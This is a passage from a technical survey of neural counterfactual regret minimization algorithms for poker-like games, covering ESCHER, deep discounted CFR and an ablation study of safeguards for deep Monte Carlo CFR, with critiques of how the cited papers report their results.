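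However, ESCHER depends on accurate values, because errors in its value network carry over directly into the regrets, whereas errors in a baseline average out. If the network always valued folding at −0.9 instead of −1 for player 2 in the bluffing game, player 1 would end up bluffing 38% of the time instead of 33%, and exploitability would stay at about 0.02 however long the run. McAleer and colleagues extend their bound to learned values by adding a term for this error.

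The values must also match the current strategies, so ESCHER retrains the network on every iteration with separately collected games. If those games followed only the current strategies, they would not include actions the players had stopped using, and the regrets for those actions would depend on the network's extrapolation.

### Discounted neural CFR

Deep CFR and DREAM approximate ordinary CFR or its linearly weighted version. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, from November 2025, approximates faster update rules that reset negative totals to zero and discount old ones. Averaging stored regrets cannot reproduce a reset, because the total then depends on the order in which the regrets arrived. With resets, a regret of −1 followed by +1 gives a total of 1, while +1 followed by −1 gives 0.

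The method therefore trains each new network on the previous network's output. It sets negative outputs to zero, discounts the rest, and adds the regrets from the current iteration's samples. It can then discard those samples. A predictive version trains another network on the latest regrets and adds its output as a forecast of the next iteration's regrets. Both versions use the same kind of baseline as DREAM, because ESCHER needs accurate values, which would require much more training.

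The new networks add up advantages, which are counterfactual regrets not weighted by the probability that the opponent and chance reach the information set. Advantages vary less in size, so they are easier to learn, but their total can have the wrong sign. Suppose an action's advantage is +1 in a round where the opponent and chance reach the set with probability 0.1, and −0.5 in a round where they reach it with probability 0.9. The advantages add up to +0.5, while the counterfactual regrets add up to 0.1 − 0.45 = −0.35. The paper treats its method as a weighted form of CFR and gives no regret bound.

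The experiments covered eight small games, with four runs of 10 million episodes for each method. Both new versions converged faster than DREAM and an outcome-sampling version of Deep CFR in most games. The comparison somewhat favours the new versions, because their two discounting parameters were chosen from 25 combinations based on final exploitability, while the older methods mostly used published settings.

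In flop hold'em, each method trained on 100 million episodes and then played 20,000 games against five simple rule-based programs. The forced bets were 50 and 100 chips. The basic version won 11.6 chips per game on average and the predictive version 11.3, while DREAM lost 2.0 and outcome-sampling Deep CFR lost 7.8. These results show a clear difference in playing strength against weak opponents, but they do not measure exploitability. The comparison did not include ESCHER.

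### A study of failure modes

*Robust Deep Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (September 2025) studies what can go wrong when neural networks choose the samples and supply part of the strategy. The training targets keep moving as the networks change. A sampling network may assign almost no probability to an action, which makes the importance weights very large. A poorly trained network may also bias the strategy. The study keeps regrets in tables, so it does not test networks that predict regrets, such as those in Deep CFR.

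It proposes five safeguards and removes them one at a time. Target networks are copies that the algorithm updates less often, to keep the targets steady. Exploration mixing adds uniform sampling. A variance objective trains the sampling network to avoid large weights, prioritized replay reuses the samples with the largest prediction errors, and baseline subtraction reduces noise. The table gives final exploitability after 10,000 iterations in Kuhn poker and 50,000 in Leduc. The paper does not say whether it halves the sum when calculating exploitability.

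| Configuration | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0.156 | 0.370 |
| All five | 0.172 | 0.338 |
| All except exploration mixing | 0.063 | 0.338 |
| All except prioritized replay | 0.148 | 0.239 |
| All except target networks | 0.164 | 0.446 |
| All except the variance objective | 0.163 | 0.332 |
| All except baseline subtraction | 0.183 | 0.322 |

The paper concludes that a safeguard's value depends on the size of the game, and that exploration mixing hurts in small games but helps in larger ones. The Leduc results do not support the claim that it helps in larger games, since exploitability was 0.3383 with exploration mixing and 0.3378 without it. The abstract also understates the best Leduc result, reporting a 23.5% improvement over no safeguards when the figures give 36%.

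A more serious problem is that the paper reports one number per configuration, with no repeated runs or margins of error. Its tests suggest that chance or poor default settings strongly affect the results. In Kuhn poker, it reports results for nine other settings of the exploration rate, the target networks and the variance objective. All nine, ranging from 0.075 to 0.163, did better than the full configuration's 0.172. Much of the apparent benefit of removing exploration mixing may therefore come from an unusually bad result for the full configuration.

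Among the Kuhn settings, lower exploration rates gave better results, with 0.078 at a rate of 0.05 and 0.163 at 0.2, so heavy exploration plausibly does some harm in this game. However, Kuhn poker has only 12 information sets and Leduc only 936, so both fit easily in a table. The same safeguards have not been tested in games that need a network.
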